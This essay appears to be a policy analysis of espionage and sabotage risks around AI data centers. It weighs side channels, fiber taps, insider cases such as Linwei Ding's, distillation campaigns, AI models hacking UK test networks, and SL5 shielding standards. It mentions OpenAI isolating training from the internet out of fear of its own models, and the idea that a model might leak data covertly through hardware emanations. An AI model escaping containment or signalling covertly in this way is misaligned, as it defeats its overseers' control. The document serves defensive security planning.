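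Sun and colleagues point out that standards for air-gapped networks mostly focus on cutting the computers' own connections and don't cover commercial wireless devices within about 100 meters. A company can search its own property for these devices, but not its neighbors'. This gives it some reason to want control of the land within that range, but not of the ten miles beyond it.

### Wireless and fiber links

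A communications link is designed to carry data clearly and quickly, so a spy who taps one doesn't have to interpret faint leaks. A wireless network carrying 50 million bits a second could move a trillion 8-bit weights in less than two days. Most Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices work over tens of meters, although a directional antenna can reach them from farther away.

Encryption normally makes intercepted wireless traffic unreadable, so flaws in the devices themselves are often a bigger worry. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe eight Bluetooth flaws, disclosed in 2017, that could have let an attacker within range take over devices without the owner doing anything. They affected about 5.3 billion devices. In 2024, researchers found flaws in a brand of industrial wireless equipment that could have let someone nearby run their own code on it. Both a neighbor and a visitor in the parking lot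 could exploit flaws like these.

The simplest defense is to have no wireless equipment near the machines that matter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' protections against leading state hackers include banning wireless internet in secure work areas and searching for unapproved connected devices. A company could do this fairly easily in a server hall, where the important machines use cables anyway, but it would be more annoying in an office.

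The light in a fiber-optic cable stays inside the glass, so an antenna outside the fence picks up nothing from it. A spy has to reach the cable or the equipment at either end. A tap could be very valuable, since a single link running at 100 billion bits a second would carry a trillion 8-bit weights in 80 seconds. Tapping matters more as companies train models across several sites, because the data has to travel between them.

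Harris and Harris report that, according to former cyber operators, even "dark fiber" between data centers is highly vulnerable to attacks by foreign governments. Dark fiber is spare cable that a company can lease for its own private use. The details of these attacks aren't public, so we can't easily judge how difficult they are or how often they have succeeded. The claim is believable because someone could reach a long cable at many points, and guards at the data center can't watch them all.

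A private cable can run for hundreds of miles, and the best place to tap it may be far from the compute site. Restricting who owns land within a mile of the campus would protect only the last mile of cable, whereas encrypting everything before it leaves the building protects the whole route. A spy could still record the encrypted data and hope to decrypt it years later, perhaps with a quantum computer. This is one reason Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend quantum-resistant encryption. A spy who stole the right key could also read the data.

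### Watching the site

Some collection needs no special equipment. A neighbor within sight of the data center can watch shifts change, see contractors come and go, and count delivery trucks, which might reveal when new chips arrive. A camera on a pole could do the same.

A neighbor could observe things a satellite would miss, because a satellite may pass at the wrong moment and can't read a badge. However, companies announce a lot about their data centers, and permits contain more. Knowing the exact day a shipment arrived, rather than just the month, is probably worth little unless the spy plans to act on it, such as by approaching one of the drivers. Companies can also use plain packaging, unmarked vehicles and covered loading docks to hide deliveries.

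Power readings taken once a minute could be enough to show when a large training run starts, stops or fails, though 1,440 numbers a day are far too few to contain a model. The electric utility measures the site's power use directly, so a spy might do better to hack the utility or recruit someone who works there than to collect readings from nearby. A company can make its power use less informative by smoothing it with batteries or running other work when training pauses.

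### Listening to the people

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a method can leak through a chat at a party or a screen that someone happens to see. People talk at roughly 150 words a minute, or about 120 bits a second if each word takes six characters and each character takes 8 bits. At that rate, reading out a trillion weights would take more than 2,000 years. But a researcher who explains why an experiment worked has already picked out the valuable part, so five minutes may be enough to reveal it.

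Surveillance equipment works over useful distances. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a handheld directional microphone with a manufacturer-stated effective range of 150 meters, which would probably be shorter on a busy street. A 1980 court case involved US drug agents who had used a telescope to read labels on containers in an apartment across the street. In 2014, researchers at MIT recovered understandable speech from high-speed video of objects such as a bag of chips, which vibrated slightly as people spoke. A closed window therefore may not protect a conversation if a spy can see through it.

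Screens also emit radio signals that can reveal what they display. A typical monitor redraws its picture 60 times a second, so an eavesdropper gets many chances to record the same page of code. Researchers showed long ago that they could reconstruct a television's picture from its emanations, and others have since done the same with phone screens they could not see. This is much easier than Kraken's task, because the screen repeats exactly what the spy wants to read. It also works on laptops in ordinary, unshielded offices.

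Getting inside an office is often easier still. In 2016, security testers tried to get sensitive information from 46 companies in eight countries just by looking at what was visible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the testers succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and that almost half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. These weren't necessarily AI companies, and companies with the most valuable secrets may be more careful.

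Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose mostly familiar defenses, starting with blocking the view through windows and keeping sensitive papers off desks. Against leading state spies, they add soundproof rooms, noise at the windows, privacy screens and rules about where people can work remotely. At their highest security level, nobody works on the most sensitive methods from home. Some researchers would hate this, and losing its best people over it might hurt a company more than losing a few secrets.

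Harris and Harris suggest a more drastic solution. They argue that a national project to build very advanced AI should move its research to new buildings far from urban areas, because spies can easily disguise surveillance as normal business in a crowded city. They admit that some researchers wouldn't want to leave San Francisco. If the new offices were on the same campus as the chips, conversations, screens and researchers' homes would also be close to the compute site, making the surrounding land more valuable to a spy.

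## Which routes known espionage has taken

Spies don't always choose the method an engineer would expect, so it helps to look at what they have done. In the public record of Chinese espionage in the United States, hacking is the most common route, and theft by employees is probably second. The record also includes cases in which a spy had to be near the target, but these are much rarer.

### What the counts show

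The think tank CSIS lists 224 publicly reported incidents of Chinese espionage against the United States from 2000 to early 2023. Among the cases where it could identify the actor and the intent, 46 percent involved hacking, usually by groups tied to the Chinese state. About 54 percent of the incidents targeted commercial technology, 29 percent military technology, and 17 percent information about civilian agencies or politicians.

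Insiders account for many of the other entries, though CSIS doesn't give their share. Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer, stole secrets about the Space Shuttle and a military transport plane, and prosecutors concluded that he had been taking orders from China since at least 1979. Peter Kisang Kim, who worked at the chip company Broadcom for more than twenty years, was sentenced to eight months in prison for stealing designs for chips used in large data centers before he joined a Chinese startup.

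The list leaves out smuggling cases and more than 1,200 lawsuits in which American companies accused Chinese ones of stealing intellectual property. It also includes accusations that later failed, such as the case against Baimadajie Angwang, a New York police officer. Prosecutors charged him in 2020 with acting as a Chinese agent and dropped the charges in January 2023.

Counting incidents also understates the scale of hacking. In March 2021, Chinese government hackers used flaws in Microsoft's email software to steal data from over 30,000 organizations. CSIS counts this as one incident, the same as when an engineer walks out with one company's files. If CSIS counted victims instead, hacking's share would be far higher than 46 percent.

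CSIS mentions "buying property next to a military or research facility" as one of China's unconventional approaches, but none of the incidents it lists depended on land near the target. The closest may be a 2013 case in which six Chinese nationals conspired to steal valuable seeds from DuPont, Monsanto and another company. One of them drew attention by digging in an Iowa cornfield, where he had to go because the seeds were in the ground.

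Newer counts give little information about routes. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Threat Snapshot* (2025) found more than 60 cases in four years, but these include obstruction of justice and harassment of dissidents as well as theft of secrets. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, has documented 855 cases. According to Probe International's *Inside the PRC Intelligence Machine Working on U.S. Soil* (2025), the Ministry of State Security was responsible for about half of them and the Chinese military for almost 30 percent. This breakdown doesn't show whether they used a hacker, an employee or a warehouse.

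Spies can also do more damage through a route they use less often. Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a report from the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls insiders "the most damaging vector" of Chinese economic espionage. This is compatible with the CSIS numbers, because one engineer who understands a product can do more harm than dozens of hackers who steal files they can't use.

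The CSIS survey also bears on the argument about discrimination. It found that private Chinese citizens carried out 41 percent of the incidents. According to the survey, nationality predicts espionage but ethnicity does not, and Americans of Chinese descent are "very unlikely to be recruited." Land laws that exempt U.S. citizens fit this finding better than laws based on ancestry would.

However, the 41 percent figure is very weak evidence about a typical Chinese citizen. It represents about 92 incidents in more than twenty years, while over 250,000 Chinese students attend American universities in a typical recent year. Even if many incidents never became public, nearly all Chinese citizens in the United States would have nothing to do with spying.

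### What thieves have taken from AI companies

The best-documented case of theft from an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer.

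The files described the custom AI chips in Google's data centers, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A foreign service that wanted to know how Google's compute sites worked would have learned far more from these files than from watching a building for years. Ding didn't need to be near a compute site to get the files.

The files Ding took were also small. If each page held 3,000 characters, two thousand pages would come to about 48 million bits. In principle, a hidden transmitter sending a thousand bits a second could have sent that much out of a building in about 13 hours. But a spy would first have had to get the transmitter in and find the right files, whereas Ding already had a password.

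While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and then founded his own Chinese AI company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage is the more serious crime and requires that the person intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

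On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions but kept the theft convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Ding had applied for a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, and prosecutors thought this helped show whom he meant to benefit. Chhabria disagreed, writing that the evidence "merely suggested" that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

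On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. The State Department later sanctioned Ding's business network, and he is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

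The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes the remaining case against Ding as theft, "serious but ordinary". Whether he was working for Beijing or for himself matters little to the question of proximity. His case shows how much an employee can take, and a government that recruited someone with the same access could get the same files. But it is weak evidence about how Chinese intelligence targets AI companies, because nobody proved that Chinese intelligence was involved.

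The same caution applies to the best-known hack of an AI company. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI.

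OpenAI's executives thought the hacker was acting alone and knew of no link to another country's government. They told employees about the breach in April 2023 but didn't tell the public or the FBI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked there at the time, sent the board a memo arguing that the company wasn't doing enough to keep the Chinese government from stealing its secrets.

If an individual could read those discussions, a state hacking group probably could have too. The stolen details were the kind researchers mention in conversation, and a spy with a directional microphone might have hoped to overhear some of them, but the hacker could read them without being in San Francisco.

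Some rivals have avoided breaking in by using distillation, which only requires asking the model questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI (2026) accused those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies say this copying was the core of the companies' strategy for developing AI and saved them time and money.

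Distillation gives the copier examples of good answers, not the original model's weights. The copier still needs chips and engineers to train a new model, which may be worse than the original. But examples are much easier to get than weights. If we assume, for illustration, that each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens of about four characters, the whole collection would take up 64 gigabytes, all of it sent by Anthropic's own servers to the people asking.

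Whether these distillation campaigns count as espionage is debatable. Anthropic describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate technique, but objects to the fake accounts and to the use of Claude from places where it doesn't offer the service. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The three agencies say the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them. Still, a company that can improve its models through distillation has less reason to want a listening post near a data center.

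No foreign service is publicly known to have collected information from land beside an AI compute site. The Cheyenne mine comes closest, but no official has publicly said that anyone there spied on Microsoft's data center. The attack on an AI data center that Gladstone AI's consultants heard about could in theory be such a case, since nobody has said publicly how the thieves got in.

### When spies had to get close

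Intelligence services do use close access when the target is valuable enough. In April 2018, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports. They parked a rental car beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment in the trunk for breaking into the organization's Wi-Fi. The organization was then examining the nerve agent used in England against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy.

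Dutch intelligence caught the Russian GRU officers within days and sent them home, which ended the operation. The officers left behind their equipment, including a laptop with traces of earlier trips to other countries, and the Dutch government later published their names, passports and photographs. Hackers who stay in Moscow don't risk being caught on site.

According to a US indictment from October 2018, GRU hackers would first try to get in remotely. If they couldn't steal a password, or if the account they broke into didn't have access to the right information, a team would travel to the target. In 2016, for example, officers went to Switzerland and broke into the Wi-Fi of a hotel where anti-doping officials were staying. They got into a Canadian official's laptop and used it to reach the Canadian anti-doping agency's network.

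These operations are the best evidence that being near a target can give spies access they can't get by hacking from abroad. They are much weaker evidence that it matters who owns the land, because the officers needed only a parking space and some hotel rooms. The officers were after networks that ordinary office workers and guests used, and the equipment in the trunk would have been of little use against important machines connected by cable in a building without Wi-Fi.

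Four years later, Russian hackers got close to a target without traveling. In early 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, they broke into an organization in Washington that did work related to Ukraine, according to the security company Volexity, which investigated the break-in. The hackers had working passwords for the organization's accounts but couldn't use them over the internet because the accounts required a second proof of identity. The office Wi-Fi required only a password.

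The hackers were thousands of miles out of range of the target's Wi-Fi, so they broke into an organization across the street and used one of its computers to connect. Volexity, which published its findings in 2024, called this the "Nearest Neighbor Attack" and linked it to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments say is part of the GRU. The method gave the hackers the same kind of nearby access as the car in The Hague, at much less risk to them.

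This case supports both sides of the argument about land. The property next door can matter even when the target has protected its internet accounts well. But the neighbor was also a victim, so a government check of its ownership would have found nothing wrong. Better security on the two networks would have helped. If a compute site has any wireless equipment, an American company across the road with poor security could be a bigger danger than a Chinese company that secures its network well.

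The bugged typewriters in Moscow are different because they sent new information for years, which made a permanent listening post nearby useful. In the United States, a foreign service would usually risk a police search of such a post unless it was in an embassy or consulate.

### China's new embassy in London

In January 2026, the British government approved China's plan for a very large embassy at Royal Mint Court, near the Tower of London. Fiber-optic cables that carry data for London's financial firms run close to the site, and opponents feared that China would use the building to tap them.

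The heads of MI5 (the domestic security service) and GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency) wrote that it wasn't realistic to eliminate every risk from any foreign embassy, but they considered the protections planned for the embassy proportionate. They also saw some security advantages in bringing China's diplomatic premises in London together on one site, which would presumably make them easier to watch.

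An embassy is in one respect a harder case than a warehouse beside a compute site, because British police can't enter it without permission and the government can't inspect it the way American officials could inspect the Cheyenne mine. If the security services could accept an embassy next to important cables, that suggests a government can sometimes manage the risk from a hostile neighbor without removing it.

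However, the decision depended on more than security, because Britain also wanted better relations with China and permission to rebuild its own embassy in Beijing. MI5 and GCHQ may also have accepted a risk to financial data that they wouldn't accept for the weights of an advanced AI model. And a company can protect a cable by encrypting its traffic or moving the cable, while a server hall is much harder to move.

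Residents of the neighboring flats prepared a legal challenge to the embassy. A court reviewing a planning decision mostly considers whether ministers followed the law, so even a ruling against the embassy would be poor evidence that China could tap the cables.

### What the public record misses

All these cases became public because somebody detected the spying and somebody chose to disclose it. Hacking helps a spy avoid attention only in the short term, because hackers leave traces in the target's computer records that investigators can find months later. Companies like Volexity have a business reason to publish what they find, since a good investigation attracts customers. Insiders leave records too, and prosecutors announce their arrests, but a receiver that only picks up signals leaves no such records.

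Even a discovered operation can stay secret. The OpenAI breach became public in July 2024, more than a year after executives told employees about it, and only because two people described it anonymously to a reporter. If the FBI found a listening post beside a data center, it might keep the discovery secret so it could watch the people running it or send them false information. CSIS acknowledges that its list probably underestimates the amount of spying.

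A simple calculation shows how much this bias could matter. Suppose that listening from nearby property makes up 5 percent of Chinese spying operations in the United States. If every kind of operation were equally likely to become public, the chance that none of 224 public cases involved nearby property would be about one in 100,000. But if 20 percent of other operations became public and only 1 percent of nearby listening operations did, that chance would be about 55 percent, so the absence of such cases would be unsurprising.

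With the same detection rates, though, if half of all operations relied on nearby property, the chance of seeing none in 224 cases would be about one in 56,000. These rates are invented, and the true detection rate for listening posts could be even lower. But if nearby property is China's main way of spying, American investigators must either almost never find it, even by accident, or have kept nearly every discovery secret.

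Expert judgment can partly make up for missing cases. RAND's 2024 report rated how feasible each of 38 techniques for stealing weights would be for five categories of attacker. The ratings cover physical break-ins, side channels and the recruitment of insiders, so they include routes that rarely appear in court records. But they are opinions, and they predate the Kraken experiment.

The ratings also measure what an attacker could do, which can be very different from what it would choose to do. A leading intelligence service might be able to read signals from a server hall and still prefer to pay an employee, because that is cheaper and gets better information. Bribery takes money and some skill with people, so many attackers could try it. Side channels take rare expertise that probably only a few governments have, and those governments are also the best at keeping their operations secret.

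The lack of cases at AI data centers is weaker evidence than the lack of cases in general, because there hasn't been much time to find any. The CSIS list ends in February 2023, before companies built today's largest AI campuses. The Moscow typewriters went undetected for about eight years, much longer than any of these campuses has been open.

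## Whether stronger computer security pushes spies toward the site

The known cases mostly show what spies did when hacking was fairly easy. If AI companies make hacking much harder, the same spies may change their methods. According to this substitution argument, spies take the easiest route that works, so close access becomes more valuable as the other routes close. The argument has some support outside AI, since Russia's GRU generally tried hacking from home before sending officers abroad, as it did to The Hague.

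### A worked example

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants one company's model weights and can choose among three routes. The numbers here are invented. The average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success, so a $5 million remote intrusion that works half the time costs $10 million per success. The company then improves its computer security and watches its employees more closely, but does nothing about the land around the site.

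| Route | Cost of an attempt | Chance of success before | Cost per success before | Chance of success after | Cost per success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intrusion | $5 million | 50% | $10 million | 2% | $250 million |
| Insider | $4 million | 20% | $20 million | 4% | $100 million |
| Close access | $6 million | 10% | $60 million | 10% | $60 million |

Before the improvements, the service would hack the company. Afterwards close access is the cheapest route, although it is no easier than it was.

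Close access becomes the cheapest route only if the hackers' chance of success falls below about 8 percent and the insiders' chance falls below about 7 percent. A company that secured its network but did not guard against insiders would push the intelligence service toward employees rather than the site, which would cost the service $20 million per success.

Spies also have limited budgets. RAND's fourth category of attacker has about $10 million for an operation. Before the computer security improvements, a service with that budget could try hacking twice and would have a 75 percent chance of getting the weights, if the attempts are independent. Afterwards, its best plan is to try one insider and one close-access operation, which together have about a 14 percent chance. The improvements make the company much safer, even though they push spies toward the site.

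Physical protection is worth more in the second situation. In the first, blocking close access completely would make no difference, because the service wasn't going to use it. In the second, it would cut the service's best chance from about 14 percent to 8 percent. The argument therefore gives companies with very good computer security a reason to review their physical protection, though it doesn't justify neglecting computer security.

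The service might also give up if it values the weights at less than $60 million. It would then do better to train its own model on the target model's answers, a method called distillation, or wait for a rival developer to release something similar. The substitution argument therefore applies mainly to the few governments that badly want a particular model and can afford several failed attempts.

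### AI is making hacking cheaper

The example assumes that defenders can get well ahead of hackers, but some recent evidence suggests otherwise. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a series of simulated company networks to test how well AI models can hack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break all the way through one of these networks, a small and weakly defended one. On December 1, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest network, Zero Energy, without human help in every run they completed.

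AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a test network called Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier test networks contained a deliberate weak path for the models to find, but this one did not. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and one took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

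The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The test conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. A foreign intelligence service could use its own model without safeguards, so for that kind of attacker the missing safeguards matter less than the missing defenders. Someone stealing a terabyte of weights has to stay unnoticed while the data leaves, and staff at a well-run compute site would be watching for that.

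The target was also quite different from an isolated training cluster. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as an "enterprise network", the kind that connects a company's office computers and servers. The result is therefore more alarming for the places where researchers keep their methods than for machines with no outside connection. The $168 covers only the model's work, and a whole espionage operation would also need people to choose targets, hide the activity and use the stolen information.

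The most difficult targets may still be too hard for AI models. In tests described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular had the model look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". However, the comparison didn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer and much cheaper of the two models that beat Zero Energy.

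Progress has also been faster than AISI expected. One measure is the longest hacking task, by the time human experts need for it, that a model can complete with an 80 percent success rate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year instead of threefold. Newer models then exceeded the revised projection too.

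A foreign service doesn't need access to OpenAI's models to benefit from this. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and later tests found a smaller gap. AISI warns that these results don't show whether open models will match the most recent jumps. If they do, today's impressive hacking abilities could be available to many governments within about a year.

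Cheaper hacking weakens the argument that stronger computer security pushes spies toward the site. Suppose AI reduces the cost of a remote attempt in the example from $5 million to $500,000, but the company's defenses keep the chance of success at 2 percent. Hacking then costs $25 million per success and is the cheapest route again. To make close access cheaper than hacking, the company would have to reduce the hackers' chance of success to below 1 percent.

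Defenders can use the same models to look for weaknesses before an attacker does, so AI might lower an attack's chance of success as well as its cost. A company that runs such a search every night has an advantage over a spy who has to avoid attention. But the company must fix every flaw it finds, including those in software it bought, while the spy needs only one that the company missed.

### OpenAI has taken training off the internet

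The surest way to stop a remote attack is to remove the connection it depends on, and at least one leading company has started to do this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) says that the company now trains its most advanced models with no live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that the training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

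OpenAI's main worry in cutting off internet access for frontier model training seems to be what its own models might do. The decision followed a series of incidents, according to Campbell (2026) in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), the company cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring systems and the security of internet infrastructure. None of these reasons is specifically about foreign spies, though the limits of infrastructure security apply to them too.

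Still, measures meant to contain a model can also stop hackers. In August, OpenAI had already said that it was separating riskier work from the internet and making sure that someone who broke into one part of its systems wouldn't automatically reach the rest. It had also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that users and programs hold even when they don't need them. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company saying that these controls "help protect our research environment against attacks". If a company isolates its training machines because it fears its own models, close access could become more valuable to spies relative to remote hacking, even if the company never considered espionage.

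But a system without live internet access may not have an air gap. Engineers still have to get code and data to the training machines and results back from them, and a hacker who controls an engineer's computer might be able to use the same path. OpenAI also has an alarm for models that reach the internet, which suggests it thinks one might.

A company also has to put a finished model where its customers can use it. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes the gateway in an AI data center that takes in outside requests and passes them to the machines running the model. The same part of the network may fetch data from outside and share data with others, so it faces more threats than its equivalent in a scientific supercomputer. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security sites could limit how fast data passes through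 these gateways.

Spies may therefore respond to an air gap by hacking a site that serves customers instead of finding another way into the training site, an option that the three-route example leaves out. The substitution argument applies best to a model that the company uses only internally, perhaps for its own AI research, because that model may exist only on isolated machines.

### What security designers recommend

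Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft SL5 standard for this kind of model. Its main use case is a company close to automating its own AI research, and its adversary is a state that can spend up to $1 billion. Contributors included people from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former NSA cybersecurity director.

Thiergart and colleagues want the company to close every route at once. They would keep the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated sections of an already air-gapped network. Each enclave would be in a single building, with a physical limit on its outgoing connection that is meant to stop a thief from removing the weights even if the other defenses fail. Anything too large for that connection would have to leave on encrypted drives.

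The rooms around this network, known as Red Zones, follow the US government's rules for buildings that hold top intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that muffles conversations and blocks radio signals. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and they must be shielded and impossible to open. Special power equipment stops anyone from learning about the work through the electrical supply. Wireless devices are forbidden, so all the equipment uses cables.

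Racks that run the most sensitive models get a second layer of shielding. The draft requires a reduction of 100 decibels, so one ten-billionth of the signal's power gets through. In open air, moving an antenna from 1 meter to 100 kilometers away would weaken the signal by the same amount. The requirement covers frequencies from 1,000 hertz to 10 billion hertz, including the signal in the Kraken experiment. A badly sealed door or cable opening would let much more through, so the company would have to keep testing the racks after installing them.

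The draft gives two reasons for the racks: capable states can extract sensitive information from emanations, and an advanced AI model might learn to send messages by changing the emanations of its own hardware. In the second case, the model could send information, perhaps to a receiver outside, without a spy planting anything. This is speculative, but it would give a company that worries about its own models another reason to install shielding.

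Thiergart and colleagues leave open how much shielding a site needs, including which TEMPEST class should apply to Red Zones and whether the racks need the full 100 decibels. The class matters for the argument about land because it depends partly on how close an outsider can get. NATO's equipment classes range from protection against an eavesdropper about a meter away to protection against one about 100 meters away. A company that controls all the land within 100 meters of its building might therefore be able to choose a less demanding class than one whose building is next to a public road.

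More ordinary security standards would leave a site in the position the substitution argument describes. FAI surveyed some of the most widely used ones, including NIST's general list of security controls and the international standard ISO 27001, and found that they weren't designed for AI training. Most of them help a company protect its networks and accounts but usually do little about emanations. A company could therefore follow them carefully and become much harder to hack, yet still have an unshielded building.

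FAI also thinks that physical attacks become more relevant when the adversary is a more sophisticated state. That fits the substitution argument, since these are the states that have the resources to try something else when hacking fails. But it could also mean that only sophisticated states have the skills for close access, regardless of how well the company defends against hackers.

NIST may eventually fill the gap. Its July 2026 draft, by Guo and Tomlinson, covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related project. Dividing the work this way is reasonable and doesn't mean that NIST considers the perimeter unimportant. But companies may get detailed advice about their networks first and choose their sites before the rest arrives.

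That order would be expensive to reverse, because shielding is hard to add to a finished building. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Their draft therefore concentrates on buildings and hardware that take years to plan.

Stronger computer security has pushed few spies toward the site so far. The Institute for Security and Technology, which runs the task force behind the SL5 draft, says that even the best current practices at AI companies fall short of SL5. Without a change of course, it expects companies to automate much of their AI research before they reach that level. If so, the most valuable models will sit for a while on networks that a capable state can still hack, and such a state will have little need to spy from nearby.

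### Why employees and suppliers may come next

Even if a company shuts out hackers, spies may turn to insiders rather than close access. The worked example made close access the cheapest route by assuming that the company could cut an insider's chance of success from 20 percent to 4 percent. If the company cut that chance only to 10 percent, recruiting an insider would cost $40 million per success, still cheaper than close access.

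Thiergart and colleagues call for extensive protections against insiders. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances could enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. Two people would have to approve important operations on the weights. Staff with the most access would face interviews, intensive monitoring of their work on the most sensitive systems, and restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

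These rules should help most against a single employee who tries to carry something out of the site. If each of two approvers independently had a 4 percent chance of being disloyal, the chance that both were disloyal would be 0.16 percent. But two people who share a recruiter or trust each other too much aren't independent.

A private company also can't investigate people the way a government can. The SL5 draft calls private vetting "inherently limited" and leaves open whether the government will have to take part. It expresses less confidence about staff than about physical measures, such as the windowless rooms and shielded racks it requires. Engineers have no test for loyalty comparable to measuring how much signal gets through a wall.

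Suppliers are another candidate. FAI points out that only a few companies make the specialized chips and network equipment for AI, so buyers have limited power to insist on better security. Thiergart and colleagues tell companies to negotiate security features while a chip is being designed, because nobody can add them afterwards. They also note that the protections in current commercial AI chips aren't meant to stop someone who can physically attack the hardware, such as a technician inside the building.

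Inspection will catch only some tampering. The draft has companies test a sample of their AI chips before accepting them. If someone had altered 10 chips in a shipment of 10,000, a company that tested 100 at random would have only about a 10 percent chance of picking at least one altered chip. Other checks, such as refusing to run software without a valid signature, might still stop an altered chip from doing much harm.

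Suppose, again with invented numbers, that tampering with a supplier's equipment costs $15 million and works 30 percent of the time. Each success then costs $50 million on average, slightly less than with close access. At an air-gapped site, though, the altered part may be unable to send data out without a receiver nearby. If the receiver adds $3 million and works half the time, each success costs $120 million. An air gap can therefore make a nearby room useful to a spy who has already used another route, even when the room would be a poor choice on its own.

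Shielding works no matter who the neighbor is, and it could raise the cost of close access far more than a land restriction would. In the original example, suppose shielding lowers the chance that close access succeeds from 10 percent to 0.5 percent. The cost per success rises from $60 million to $1.2 billion, more than RAND expects even the most capable attackers to spend on a single operation. Now suppose the company has no shielding, but a land restriction forces the service to set up a better front company, raising the cost of an attempt from $6 million to $8 million. Close access then costs $80 million per success and is still the cheapest of the three routes.

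## Whether sabotage requires a base nearby

Much of what makes a compute site hard to spy on from outside, such as encryption and radio shielding, does little to protect it from sabotage. A spy who received a thousand bits a second would need centuries to collect a large model, but a saboteur who only wants the site to stop working doesn't have to receive any data.

A saboteur also needs to succeed only once. Suppose investigators have a 5 percent chance each month of discovering a hostile operation beside a data center. A listening post would then have about a 29 percent chance of lasting two years, while a saboteur who needs to be there for a week would have about a 99 percent chance of going undiscovered. Property is most useful for a long stay, so a saboteur may need it less than a spy does.

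The damage can last much longer than the attack because, as Harris and Harris report, many critical data center parts are on back order for several years. How much a company loses depends on whether it can move its work to another site and whether it has kept a copy of its weights elsewhere. Someone could also do lasting harm by corrupting a model's training data, but they could do that from anywhere, so proximity matters mostly for attacks on the site itself.

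### Gladstone AI's estimate

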